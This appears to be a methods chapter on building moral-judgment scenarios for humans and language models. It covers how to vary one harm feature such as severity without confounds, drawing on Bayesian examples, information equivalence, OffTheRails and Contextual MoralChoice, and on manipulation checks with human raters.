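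Gray, Schein and Ward's "The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition" (2014) tested whether people perceive harm in acts that most researchers would code as victimless, such as sexually defiling a corpse. According to Royzman and colleagues, the results suggest that people quickly and automatically infer harm where they see a wrong. The speed is important to the theory because harm that people mention only after reflection could be an excuse for a verdict they have already reached, as Haidt suspected of his students. The acts are also very odd, and Gray and Keeney have objected to how researchers sample such scenarios.

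DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023), in *Purity is still a problem*, extend the theory to what they call abstract harms, which some people perceive and others do not. Their best example is the special diet that Oriya Hindu Brahmins follow after a death. An American researcher would probably code a breach of the diet as harmless, but the Brahmins believe that a breach delays the dead person's reincarnation, so for them the act has a victim. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, go further. They say that because harm is a matter of perception, scientific evidence that genetically modified food is harmless is irrelevant to the moral question.

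Critics think this makes the theory too easy to confirm. Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto replied in a post for SPSP. They defend a rival account, moral foundations theory, which holds that people are born prepared to moralise at least five kinds of concern, including harm, loyalty and purity. They complain that Gray and his colleagues count any personal, group, institutional or spiritual offence as harm. Impurity then becomes harm to the soul and disrespect becomes harm to authority, so they think we learn very little from the finding that everyone condemns harm. They also argue that the experiments test only the weak claim that harm is the most important moral concern, not the strong claim that all moral judgment reduces to perceived harm.

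*Moral Content Is Varied* treats a related criticism by Dahl as not quite right and restates it as a need to separate two claims. The first defines immoral acts as those that result from perceived harm, so no observation could refute it. The second is that acts already classed as immoral will always involve perceived harm, which could be false.

The critics are right that the strong claim is hard to test while "harm" is defined this loosely. In Royzman's third study, for example, 42 percent of the 53 students said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. When the researchers asked these students for a further reason, about 71 percent of the answers were about bad consequences in general. Whether these students believe in harmless wrongs or in indirect harm depends entirely on how harm is defined. Dyadic completion is less disputed, since Haidt, Graham and Ditto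 accept it too.

When harm ratings are used as a check, a high rating may be a result of the rater's moral verdict, if people see more harm in acts they already condemn. Suppose a courier hits a pedestrian, who sprains a wrist. Raters score the seriousness of the injury at 2.0 when the courier rode through a red light and at 1.4 when the light was green. The injury is the same in both versions, so the extra 0.6 points must come from something else, most likely what the raters think of the courier. Scenario writers can measure this effect directly by changing only the conduct and keeping the injury the same.

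The dispute does affect how the question should be worded. If raters are asked "How harmful was this?", they can count damage to public respect for traffic law, and their harm rating becomes almost a second verdict. The two verdicts would then correlate highly even if the injury affected neither. The construct statement limits seriousness to pain, loss of function and duration, and a rating question should have the same limits. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, also separate perceived harm from bodily arousal and from ratings of how disgusting an act is.

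### Facts that readers fill in for themselves

An author can convey the injury exactly as intended and still change something else. In another invented pair of scenarios, a man at an office party shoves a colleague, who falls over a chair. The colleague bruises an elbow in one version and fractures his skull in the other. Neither version gives a motive for the shove.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance that the man wanted to hurt his colleague and an 80 percent chance that he was fooling around. The reader also assumes that a malicious shove fractures a skull 10 percent of the time and bruises an elbow 40 percent of the time, while for horseplay the figures are 1 and 50 percent. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, then gives:

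> Chance of malice after a fracture = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.71
>
> Chance of malice after a bruise = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.17

This reader thinks malicious shoves deserve a 6 for wrongness and horseplay a 3, whatever the injury. Weighting those scores by the chance of malice in each case gives ratings of 3.5 for the bruise and 5.1 for the fracture. The gap of 1.6 points is more than three times what the construct statement requires, even though the reader gives severity no weight and has made no mistake.

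Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, named the condition that this pair violates. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about its background features. With Han and Lee's *X* for the version that the author assigns, and *B* for the background beliefs of a reader *i*, the condition is:

> *B*ᵢ(*X* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*X* = 0) for every reader *i*

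A background feature is one that the feature under study does not affect. The man's motive came before the injury, so it is a background feature and must stay the same across versions. The colleague's hospital bill results from the injury, so it can differ. Randomly assigning readers to versions makes the groups of readers comparable, but the versions can still lead them to imagine different backgrounds. If they do, the change in verdicts may be unrelated to the effect of perceived severity and can even have the wrong sign.

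Dafoe and colleagues found awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed. To show how large the problem can be, they asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, which they described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then used placebo tests, which are questions about features the edit shouldn't affect. Beliefs about all ten features differed between the plain versions, including the country's region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. The differences ran in the same directions as those between real democracies and other countries, as one would expect if readers reason roughly like the reader in the shove example.

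They also compared three remedies. Asking readers to treat the situation as a general one did almost nothing. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about these and closely related features, but large differences remained in other beliefs, such as those about religion. The best remedy was to let chance decide whether the country stayed a democracy. In this scenario, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the bullet either killed him, after which the army took over, or hit his shoulder, and the democracy survived. This made most of the background beliefs much more similar.

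A related experiment is closer to the office party scenario. One group of Americans read about a tense dispute between China and the United States, and another also read that China had shot down an American military plane. The groups differed in how hostile they thought China's military intentions were. In a second design, a Chinese plane made dangerous passes near an American one and either collided with it or narrowly missed, and perceptions of intent were similar across the two versions. The first comparison is imperfect evidence about the shove because shooting down a plane is a deliberate act, so the conduct changes along with the harm. The second suggests keeping the shove identical and varying only whether the colleague's head strikes the corner of a table or just misses it.

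If a scenario says that luck determined an injury, readers may discount the injury for that reason, so the scenario measures their reaction to bad luck as well as severity. Stating that a lottery decided the outcome also doesn't always stop readers from inferring other differences between versions of a scenario. When Dafoe and colleagues told readers that their employer assigned childcare places by lottery, those who won still pictured a somewhat different firm from those who lost. The losers may have concluded that very few places were available.

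### Language models and the problem of extra detail

Language models fill in unstated facts too. In the price experiment that Lin describes, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) presented GPT-4o-mini with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price, and left blanks for the model to fill in. As the stated price rose, the model filled in higher past prices, higher competing prices and more days until the product expired. None of these should depend on a price that a researcher picks at random.

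The initial rise in simulated demand was also implausible, since about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose. The blanks and the purchases came from separate prompts, so the experiment does not prove that the assumed prices caused the strange demand curve. The assumed prices are still a likely explanation, since a high price is less off-putting when everything else on the shelf is expensive too.

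Stating a scenario's missing facts can create a new problem when the reader is a model. Gui and Toubia specified a fixed price for the competing product in a simulation of Coca-Cola purchases. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price. In another test, as Gui and Toubia expanded their descriptions of the simulated customers from 14 characteristics to 30, the error relative to real people's choices first fell and then rose. They suggest that the cause may be focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a description mentions.

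An author could add "he did not mean to hurt him" to both versions of the office party scenario. This might keep the model from inferring malice. But the model might also treat the sentence as a complete excuse and rate both shoves at 2, and the author would wrongly conclude that severity does not affect the model's judgment.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. They argue that giving only a price makes the prompt ambiguous. It could refer to what customers do when a researcher sets the price at $8 or to what they do when the price happens to be $8, and the answers differ. Stating in the prompt that the price was random reduced the error in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. These models are now old, but a prompt with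 only a price would still be ambiguous to a more capable one.

Two things limit how far this result applies to moral benchmarks. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do, so the disclosure may not explain the whole improvement. And Gui and Toubia wanted to predict human choices, whereas a severity benchmark is meant to measure the model's own judgments. Telling the model that the researcher varied the injury at random reveals what the test is about, so the model may give the answers it associates with such tests.

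### The paths from text to verdict

The diagram shows the ways a severity score can go wrong. An arrow means "influences", and only the path in the first row is desirable.

| Path | At the office party |
|---|---|
| Edited text → perceived severity → verdict | The reader finds the fracture more serious and judges the shove more wrong because of it |
| Edited text → perceived motive → verdict | The reader infers malice from the fracture |
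| Edited text → verdict | The word "skull" raises the rating without changing any perceived feature |
| Verdict → perceived severity | A reader who condemns the man rates either injury as more serious |
| Prior beliefs → perceived severity | The reader does not believe that such a fall could only bruise an elbow |

Any of the first three rows could explain the verdicts of 3.5 and 5.1. Ratings of both severity and motive can show whether the edit changed one or both. If it changed neither and the verdicts still differ, the third row is the likely explanation, or the edit changed a feature that nobody asked about. The choice of which ratings to hold constant in a statistical analysis also depends on the diagram.

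For comparisons between models, the diagram needs another arrow, directly from prior beliefs to the verdict. Dafoe and colleagues include a similar arrow in their diagram for traits such as a reader's worldview. A stern model may rate every injury as serious and every shove as wrong, while a lenient one may rate the injuries as minor and the shoves as acceptable. Across a dozen such models, perceived severity and verdicts would correlate strongly even if no model's verdict changed when the scenario described an injured skull instead of an injured elbow.

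## Writing scenarios that change one harm feature at a time

An author who wants to change only the severity of a harm needs a list of everything that must stay the same. Moral psychologists have found many features of a harm that influence people's verdicts, and the table lists nine that a benchmark author might vary or hold constant. The examples are invented, and the last column names something else that a reader could easily think had changed too.

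| Feature | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A falling roof tile bruises a passer-by's shoulder, or breaks her spine | How careless the roofer seems |
| Number of victims | Undercooked chicken makes one diner ill, or twelve | How badly the cook runs the kitchen |
| Probability | A doctor prescribes a drug that causes strokes in one patient in 10,000, or in one in 20 | How well the doctor knows the drug |
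| Means or side effect | A landlord cuts off the heating to drive a tenant out, or to repair the boiler | What the landlord wants to achieve |
| Avoidability | A farmer floods a field that would have stayed dry, or one that the river would have flooded anyway | How much worse off the field's owner is |
| Act or omission | A nurse switches off an alarm, or notices that it is off and leaves it | Whether someone else shares the blame |
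| Physical force | A guard pushes an intruder off a ledge by hand, or with a remote-controlled gate | How sure the guard was that the man would fall |
| Closeness | A woman reports a stranger for theft, or her brother | What the report will cost her |
| Intention | A driver splashes a cyclist on purpose, or without seeing the puddle | How harmful the splash seems |

Some of these labels are ambiguous. "Closeness" can refer to the bond between the person deciding and the victim, or between a witness and a wrongdoer, and these bonds can shift a verdict in different directions. Different combinations of number and probability can also give the same expected number of injuries, as with a certain injury to one person and a one percent risk to each of 100 people. An author who says that a benchmark holds "the amount of harm" constant therefore has to specify which quantity is constant.

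### Reused, edited and generated items

The quickest way to get controlled items is to reuse scenarios from psychology experiments. These usually isolate one factor, and human data already exist for them. But there are few of them, and a model may have learned the usual verdicts along with the stories. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with large collections scraped from the internet or crowdsourced, which have plenty of items but uneven quality.

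An author can also start from a base scenario and add or replace a phrase. Most of the text stays the same, so anyone can inspect the edit. However, readers may infer more from the new words than the author intended.

A template with blanks for a language model to fill can produce hundreds of items in an afternoon, but one mistake in the template can end up in all of them. For a benchmark of fifty or so pairs, editing by hand is probably better, because someone has to read every item anyway. Templates are more useful when the author needs every combination of several features.

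### A causal template for dilemmas

OffTheRails, a benchmark by Fränken and colleagues, is an example of the template method. It is outdated as a test of models because it used GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, but it gives an unusually explicit account of how its items were created.

Each dilemma starts as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the harm is a means, arrows run from the action to the harm and then to the good outcome. If it is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. To make the harm unavoidable, the researchers add an outside cause that would produce it whatever the agent did. They also vary whether the agent causes the harm or could prevent it but does not.

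GPT-4 turned the graphs into stories in two stages. It first wrote the action, the good outcome and the harm. It could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions in one response, so the researchers requested them separately and had people supervise this stage. In the second stage, it wrote the text for the avoidable and unavoidable versions and for the acts and omissions. Combining the pieces gave eight conditions for each scenario (2 × 2 × 2), or 400 items across 50 scenarios.

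In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates a park. Residents temporarily lose access to it, which inconveniences and disappoints them. In the avoidable version, this would not happen if she left the park alone. In the unavoidable version, it would happen anyway because of a city construction mandate. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not prevent it.

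Fränken and colleagues label all three of these versions "means". But a harm is a side effect, not a means, if the good outcome would still occur without it. When someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track and it kills a man there, his death is a side effect, because the people on the main track would be just as safe if he had jumped clear. By the same test, the residents' disappointment is a side effect, since the new facilities would be no worse if nobody minded. Closing the park is arguably a means, but the story lists the closure and the disappointment together as the harm. The two-stage procedure therefore did not fully solve the problem it was meant to solve, at least in this scenario.

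Before collecting verdicts, the researchers checked how bad the harms and how good the benefits were. They had asked GPT-4 to pair mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with great ones, so that neither side would dominate. In Experiment 1, 80 people rated single sentences from ten of the scenarios on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Severe harms scored 1.42 points lower than mild harms (95 percent interval 1.32 to 1.53), while great benefits scored only 0.69 points higher than mild ones (0.59 to 0.81).

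Fränken and colleagues had predicted only the direction of these differences, and both predictions held. But the sizes matter to anyone using the full range of items. Moving from a mild dilemma to a severe one adds about twice as much harm as benefit on this scale, so the balance between them changes along with the severity. If a model then rates the severe dilemmas as less permissible, it may be giving more weight to severity, or it may be responding correctly to the worse balance of harm and benefit. The researchers used only mild dilemmas in the next experiment because their earlier work had found that severe harm can mask other effects. This avoided the problem, but it means their results apply only to mild harms.

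In Experiment 2, 100 people each judged 16 of 80 items, so each item received 20 ratings. They rated how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. The table shows the estimated differences with 95 percent credible intervals, which contain the true effect with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right.

| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
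|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As the researchers had predicted, people found harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. They also saw avoidable harm as more intentional. Avoidability affected perceived intention even more than means did, although the link with intention is the usual reason for caring about means. So the avoidability edit changes more than one feature, and some of the drop in permissibility may come from readers who inferred a worse motive. How much has to be estimated in the statistical analysis.

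### When an edit has no effect

Fränken and colleagues predicted that people would judge causing harm more harshly than failing to prevent it. They report no credible effect, although their estimate is slightly in the opposite direction and its interval just excludes zero.

The items themselves explain this result better than indifference to the distinction, which is unlikely because Spranca and colleagues found an effect of omission in 1991. In the omission version, Noor's colleague renovates the park, so the edit changes who does the work and how many people share the responsibility. It also changes what Noor would have to do to avoid the harm, since declining to start a project is easy but stopping a colleague's project takes authority she may not have. She also gets credit for the better facilities only when she does the work. Some of these changes should make her look better and others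 worse, so they could easily cancel out.

Fränken and colleagues also suspect that the extra person affects people's judgments. They suggest that people may judge failing to stop someone else differently from failing to interfere with the course of nature, as when nobody diverts a trolley. They also point out that readers may assume somebody else would renovate the park if Noor refused, a failure of information equivalence that would weaken the avoidability edit.

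A rating of the edited feature would help distinguish indifference to it from a failed edit. The researchers could have asked how far Noor herself caused the residents to lose their park. If people gave the same answer for both versions, the edit failed. If they saw her as much less of a cause when she only stood by, but judged her just as harshly, either they do not care about the distinction or another difference between the versions offset it. The intention ratings cannot replace this question, because a person can intend a harm without causing it.

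GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, like people, showed no clear effect of omission. If the edit failed, this similarity isn't evidence that models and people agree, because the results don't show how either treats omissions.

A better pair would involve only one agent. In one version, a notice closing the park takes effect on Monday if Noor signs it, and she signs it. In the other, it takes effect on Monday unless she cancels it, and she does nothing. She has the same power over the outcome in both versions.

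### Adding a clause to a base scenario

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, edited existing dilemmas instead. They started with MoralChoice, a 2023 collection by Scherrer and colleagues, and kept 544 ambiguous dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each. After a manual review, the new dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contained 302 base scenarios, only 108 of which had all three variations.

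| Version | The hostage dilemma | Average length in the dataset | Average shift among people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A gang holds hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them | 36 words | – |
| Consequentialist | Killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 46 words | 0.083 (0.04–0.13) |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 49 words | 0.105 (0.04–0.18) |
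| Relational | The hostages are the reader's own family | 38 words | 0.122 (0.05–0.19) |

The shift in the last column is the difference between two probabilities:

> Preference shift = P(rule-breaking action | edited scenario) − P(rule-breaking action | base scenario)

Sauter and Schirmer estimate each of a model's probabilities from 60 answers, with ten repetitions for each combination of three question wordings and two option orders. If a model chose to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers to the base version and 21 of 60 to the edited one, the shift would be 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. A variation's score is the average shift over all scenarios that have it.

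Of the 22 models tested, 19 usually kept to the rule in the base versions. Nearly all moved towards breaking it when the scenario changed, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15. On average, the consequentialist edits had the largest effect, followed by the emotional and the relational ones.

In a survey, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, and each person saw only one version of any scenario. The order of effects was reversed for people, with relational edits having the strongest effect. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models and people respond most strongly to different variations. But the three intervals overlap almost completely, so the survey is too small to establish the human order. Its sample was also mostly young and European.

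A more basic problem is that the variations may be mislabeled. Sauter and Schirmer state that the edits preserve the underlying physical consequences, and they instructed GPT-4o to change only how salient things are, not the core outcomes or the number of people. The hostage dilemma does not meet this standard because its consequentialist version mentions the gang killing people and committing other crimes, neither of which is stated in the base version.

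Suppose a reader imagines six hostages and gives each a 30 percent chance of dying if the leader lives, which comes to 1.8 expected deaths. After reading about innocent deaths, the reader raises the chance to 60 percent, and after reading about further crimes, adds one future victim, bringing the total to 4.6. This reader will be more willing to kill the leader because they expect more deaths if the leader lives, even if the edit did not change how they weigh consequences. A phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life", another example from Sauter and Schirmer, has the same problem unless the base version already states how many people will die on each side.

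The emotional edit may also change how severe the harm seems. A reader who sees "terrified screams" can reasonably conclude that the gang is torturing the hostages or about to kill them. The shift would then come from that belief rather than from the vivid language. The relational edit changes fewer words, but it turns "a group" into a family, which may be smaller, and gives the reader a personal loss to fear.

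Nobody measured whether readers drew these conclusions, since the survey respondents chose actions and did not rate the harm. They were instructed not to infer details that the text left out, but Royzman's interviews about the siblings showed that people can accept such an instruction without changing what they believe.

Caution is also needed because the variations only add reasons to break the rule. A model that becomes more willing to act whenever a story is longer or sounds more urgent would therefore produce positive shifts throughout. Length alone cannot explain all the shifts, because the relational versions are barely longer than the base version and still have an effect. But Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no morally irrelevant edits for comparison. A clause about the colour of the gang's van would have supplied one, and a clause about the leader's small children would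 have shown whether the models can also shift the other way.

The finding that models' choices depend on such details still stands, but these points affect how to explain it. If the consequentialist edits add harm, their large effect on models may show only that models take the new information into account.

An author who wants to change only the emphasis can put all the facts into the base version. In the base version of a revised hostage dilemma, a gang will kill all six hostages at midnight unless someone kills its leader first. The edited version adds that killing him would mean one death instead of six. Readers could already have worked this out, so the edit only makes the comparison explicit.

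### Levels of severity that also change the act

A pair of scenarios can show whether severity matters, but showing whether verdicts rise steadily with severity takes more than two levels. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a study with four levels of crime severity and four of closeness. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves. Three kinds of crime and several wordings brought the total to 1,296 prompts. All six models chose reporting more often as the crime became more serious and less often as the criminal became closer to the witness.

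The researchers used GPT-4 to help write the levels, then checked them by hand for consistency. Four annotators later judged 80 of the scenarios, but only on whether the crime should be reported and which moral values were involved. The paper describes these annotators as hired in one place and as members of the research team in another. No independent reader rated how severe the crimes were.

The study defines severity as the degree of harm, but its examples vary much more than harm. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway and the gravest is a beating that causes fractures, so the number of blows changes too, and probably the intention to injure. The mildest burglar walks in through an open back door, while the gravest cuts through a security gate, which takes tools and planning. In the fraud cases, the sum grows tenfold at each step, from $20 to $20,000, but the method also changes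 from padding a receipt to fabricating documents. These levels are reasonable for ranking how serious a crime is, but they can't be used to measure how much the harm itself counts because other features change with it.

Unmeasured levels also make it hard to compare two features. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* concludes from the wording of models' explanations that closeness influences how much they emphasise loyalty more than severity does. The comparison is per step, so it depends on the size of the steps. The step from acquaintance to friend might be larger than the step from a minor to a moderate theft. Severity might have shown the stronger influence if the researchers had chosen crimes that differed more in seriousness.

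Keeping the act the same while changing one harm feature makes some scenarios implausible. A fraudster can add $20 to a lunch receipt, but no accountant would accept a lunch receipt inflated by $20,000. When a feature normally occurs with others, the writer has to use a narrower range of values or find a situation in which the outcome depends on chance.

Falling objects suit this purpose because a small difference in where they land makes a large difference to the injury. In the following example, a roofer has not put up the required safety barrier, and a tile slips from his hand and hits a passer-by.

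| Level | Ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | It bruises her shoulder |
| 2 | It breaks her wrist, which heals in two months |
| 3 | It shatters her ankle, and she will always walk with a limp |
| 4 | It damages her spine, and she loses the use of both legs |

The roofer, the height of the roof and the missing barrier are the same at every level of severity. The missing barrier also gives readers something to condemn. If the roofer had followed all the rules, every wrongness rating might be 1, and no effect of severity could appear. The same story can provide the two controls that the construct statement requires. The first changes only the weekday. In the second, the tile bruises the shoulder of a woman who lost the use of her legs through illness years ago, which helps detect a model that reacts to any mention of paralysis.

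The order of the levels is still only a proposal. Readers may see little difference between the wrist and ankle injuries, and some may assume that a tile was thrown if it breaks someone's spine. The author needs to check both points with human ratings before using the levels.

### Confounds across a whole set of items

Checking pairs one at a time can miss a bias that runs through the whole set. If half the severe versions happen to make the agent seem more reckless and the other half less so, the errors roughly cancel in the average, but they don't cancel if they all run in the same direction. This risk is greatest when a benchmark compares categories of different stories instead of edited versions of the same story. Suppose severity averages 5.5 in 40 stories about intentional harm and 3.5 in 40 stories about accidents. The difference in verdicts then includes the effect of two points of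 severity. Adding 400 stories written in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Moral psychologists have argued for more than a decade about research that compares harmful acts, such as poisoning or assault, with "impure" acts, such as incest or drinking urine. If people judge the two kinds differently, the mind may handle them with separate systems, as moral foundations theory claims. In 2015, Gray and Keeney found that the typical impure acts in this research were both weirder and less severe than the harmful ones. Once they controlled for this, an act's weirdness predicted people's opinion of someone's character better than its category did. The differences that researchers had attributed to purity might have been reactions to weirdness.

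The objection also cast doubt on a well-known finding about intention. Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, trace the dispute to experiments that Young and Saxe published in 2011. People thought it much less wrong to poison a colleague's coffee by accident than on purpose, but for impure acts the difference was small. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur, in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, quote the average wrongness ratings from this work as 6.68 for intentional harm and 2.05 for accidental harm, a difference of 4.63 points. For eating something taboo, the averages were 6.29 and 5.28, a difference of only 1.01.

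Kupfer and colleagues found faults in the impure items besides weirdness. In one item, a person puts the couple's dead dog in the freezer, and their partner later eats it. The accidental version changes only what the eater believes, so readers may still condemn the strange decision to freeze the dog. The accidental versions of the harmful items contain no such wrongdoer. Many of the impure acts were also done to oneself, whereas most of the harmful acts hurt someone else.

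Chakroff and colleagues, Parkinson and Byrne, Kupfer and colleagues and finally Sweetman and McManus all used items that removed some of these differences.

| Study | People | What the researchers controlled | Did intention matter less for impure acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakroff and colleagues (2013) | 331 | Whether the victim was oneself or another | Yes, but the effect was smaller than in most of the 2011 experiments |
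| Parkinson and Byrne (2017) | 22 | The same, with more similar situations | Not significantly (p = .15) |
| Kupfer and colleagues (2020) | 237 | Victim, situation and severity | Not significantly (p = .079) |
| Sweetman and McManus | 234 | The same, with added ratings of weirdness | Yes, by a small amount |

In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, a man bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass. He either sees them and bakes anyway or fails to notice them. This is a much better comparison than one between a scenario about poison and one about a dead pet, because the guests, the cake and the mistake are the same in the harmful and the disgusting version.

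Their result does not show that the effect is absent. A p-value of .079 means a difference at least this large would turn up about 8 percent of the time if there were no real effect, which is weak evidence either way. The study also had only 14 scenarios. Sweetman and McManus cite a rule of thumb of at least 20, because a conclusion about impure acts in general depends on the number of acts as well as the number of raters. They also found that the original result becomes significant when the analysis treats the seven-point ratings as ordered categories, without assuming equal distances between them.

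Intention probably matters slightly less for impure acts, and badly matched items probably made the difference look much larger than it is. This small difference does not settle the argument about separate mental systems. Sweetman and McManus accept that a single system that adjusts to the kind of act could also produce it.

In the cake study, the guests eat the same cake whether or not the baker notices what is in the flour. Yet across all the scenarios, people rated intentional acts as more harmful than accidental ones, at 3.47 against 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 6, so editing the intention also changed perceived harm. The wording probably contributed, because people were asked how harmful the person's behavior was, not how harmful the result was.

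Matching also has limits. People felt much more "grossed out" by the disgusting scenarios than by the harmful ones (4.02 against 1.68), but there was no significant difference in how harmful they found them. This controls severity well, but someone who thinks that impure acts are by nature less harmful, or stranger, could object that the researchers had removed part of what they were studying. More ratings cannot resolve that objection, because it depends on what "purity" means. An author who compares categories of acts therefore has to decide in the construct statement which differences belong to the category, and then match the items on the rest.

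## Checking the harm features with human raters

An author's belief that two carefully matched versions of a scenario differ only in severity is still just an opinion. Human raters can test it before the scenario is given to any model. They report how serious the injury and how deliberate the act seem, among other features, without judging whether anyone acted wrongly.

Psychologists often skip this step. Chester and Lasko examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and found that researchers had created the vast majority for a single study without validating them first. About two fifths relied on face validity alone, meaning only that they looked as if they should work. When researchers did run a check, it was usually a single question that itself had only face validity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New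 Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, only 9 percent of the manipulations had been pilot tested or checked and also came with a citation for the validation.

### Choosing raters and keeping them apart from judges

Rating the injury to the roofer's victim could change how people then judge the roofer, so it is risky to give both tasks to the same people, even though it would save money. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) explain in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that answering a check can change what participants think next, which can remove an effect or create one. In one experiment they cite, sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if they had first described their feelings. In another line of research, the ease of a memory task affected people's later answers only if they had first rated how easy it was. In the roofer's case, people who had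 just rated the victim's spinal injury would also have learned that the researcher cares about it.

Asking for the verdict first does not solve the problem, because people who have condemned the roofer may then see more harm. Few researchers test whether the order matters. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 articles in five psychology journals and found 204 with a manipulation check. In 180 of those, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point.

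The simplest remedy is to use separate people for the ratings and the verdicts, as Fränken and colleagues did when they checked severity in OffTheRails. The author then cannot see whether people who find an injury more serious also judge the roofer more harshly. This is a small loss, since that link would only be a correlation and could run in either direction. An author who needs both answers from the same people can have half the readers of each version rate the injury before judging and the other half only judge. If the gap in verdicts between versions is the same in both halves, rating the injury first probably did not bias the comparison.

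Hauser and colleagues also advise pilot testing shortly before the main study, on people like its participants, because materials that worked 20 years ago may mean something else today. If a model benchmark has no human participants in its main study, the raters should resemble the readers for whom the construct statement defines severity, such as English-speaking adults.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful various requests to an AI assistant would be. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and people with more education gave lower ones. But personal traits on their own explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 27 percent for features of the requests. For ratings of this kind, an author with a limited budget should probably worry more about the items than about a perfectly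 balanced sample of raters. Because the study covered only one country, it is weak evidence about raters elsewhere.

Raters also have to pay attention. All 202 candidates passed Li and colleagues' literacy test, so it screened out nobody. Three instructions hidden among the items, such as to give a rating between 40 and 60, were used to check attention, and eight of the 108 participants failed this check. Hidden instructions have a drawback, because Hauser and colleagues report that people who have passed a trick question answer later ones more slowly and reflectively. Items with obvious answers are a less conspicuous check. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful requests and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 92 and 7 out of 100, respectively. For the roofer, a scratch and a death would serve as items with obvious answers.

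### Asking about more than the target feature

Researchers tend to read too much into a passed check. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, build on an argument that Sigall and Mills made in 1998. If an edit changes several things at once, a rating of one of them cannot show which one changed the outcome. For example, the severity ratings in the courier scenarios did not show that perceived recklessness had risen too. A failed check is also ambiguous, because the question may have been bad.

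Fayant and colleagues also asked 101 researchers at a social psychology conference to review an invented experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Its result clearly had other possible explanations, such as the speaker's status. Half the reviewers read that a check on likeability had succeeded, and the other half read no mention of a check. Of those who read no mention of a check, 71 percent said that adding one would justify the conclusion about likeability, but only 40 percent of those who read about the successful check said that it did. Researchers seem to value a check more when it is missing than when they have its result.

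Gruijters goes further in *Making inferential leaps* (2022), calling checks of the intended feature "at best uninformative". Among other things, the paper recommends that researchers assess how specific their manipulations are. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* disagrees, arguing that checks test an experiment's premises and encourage researchers to design better experiments.

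The critics are right to object when a researcher offers a single rating of the target feature as proof. Their argument is much weaker against a pilot study that also collects ratings of the likely confounds, since those ratings help assess specificity. Fayant and colleagues themselves make an exception for pilot testing. An ambiguous failure is also less of a problem for a benchmark author than for an experimenter, because rewriting a sentence takes less work than repeating an experiment.

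Even a good pilot study can't ask raters about every feature, so an edit can pass on all the rated features and still change one that nobody thought of. Fayant and colleagues recommend varying how an experiment produces the feature of interest, which helps here too. The same unnoticed confound is unlikely to appear in scenarios as different as a falling tile, an undercooked chicken and a collision on a ski slope.

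For the roofer, the questions might be these.

| Question, each with a seven-point scale | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| How serious is the woman's injury, counting only pain, loss of function and how long it lasts? | Severity is the target feature |
| How likely is it that the roofer wanted to hit her? | Readers may infer a motive from a grave injury |
| Before the tile fell, how likely was it that someone would be hurt? | The construct statement excludes foreseeable risk |
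| How believable is it that a falling tile caused this injury? | Readers may not accept the outcome |
| How tall is the building? | This is a placebo test |
| How careless was the roofer? | The missing barrier may seem worse after a grave injury |

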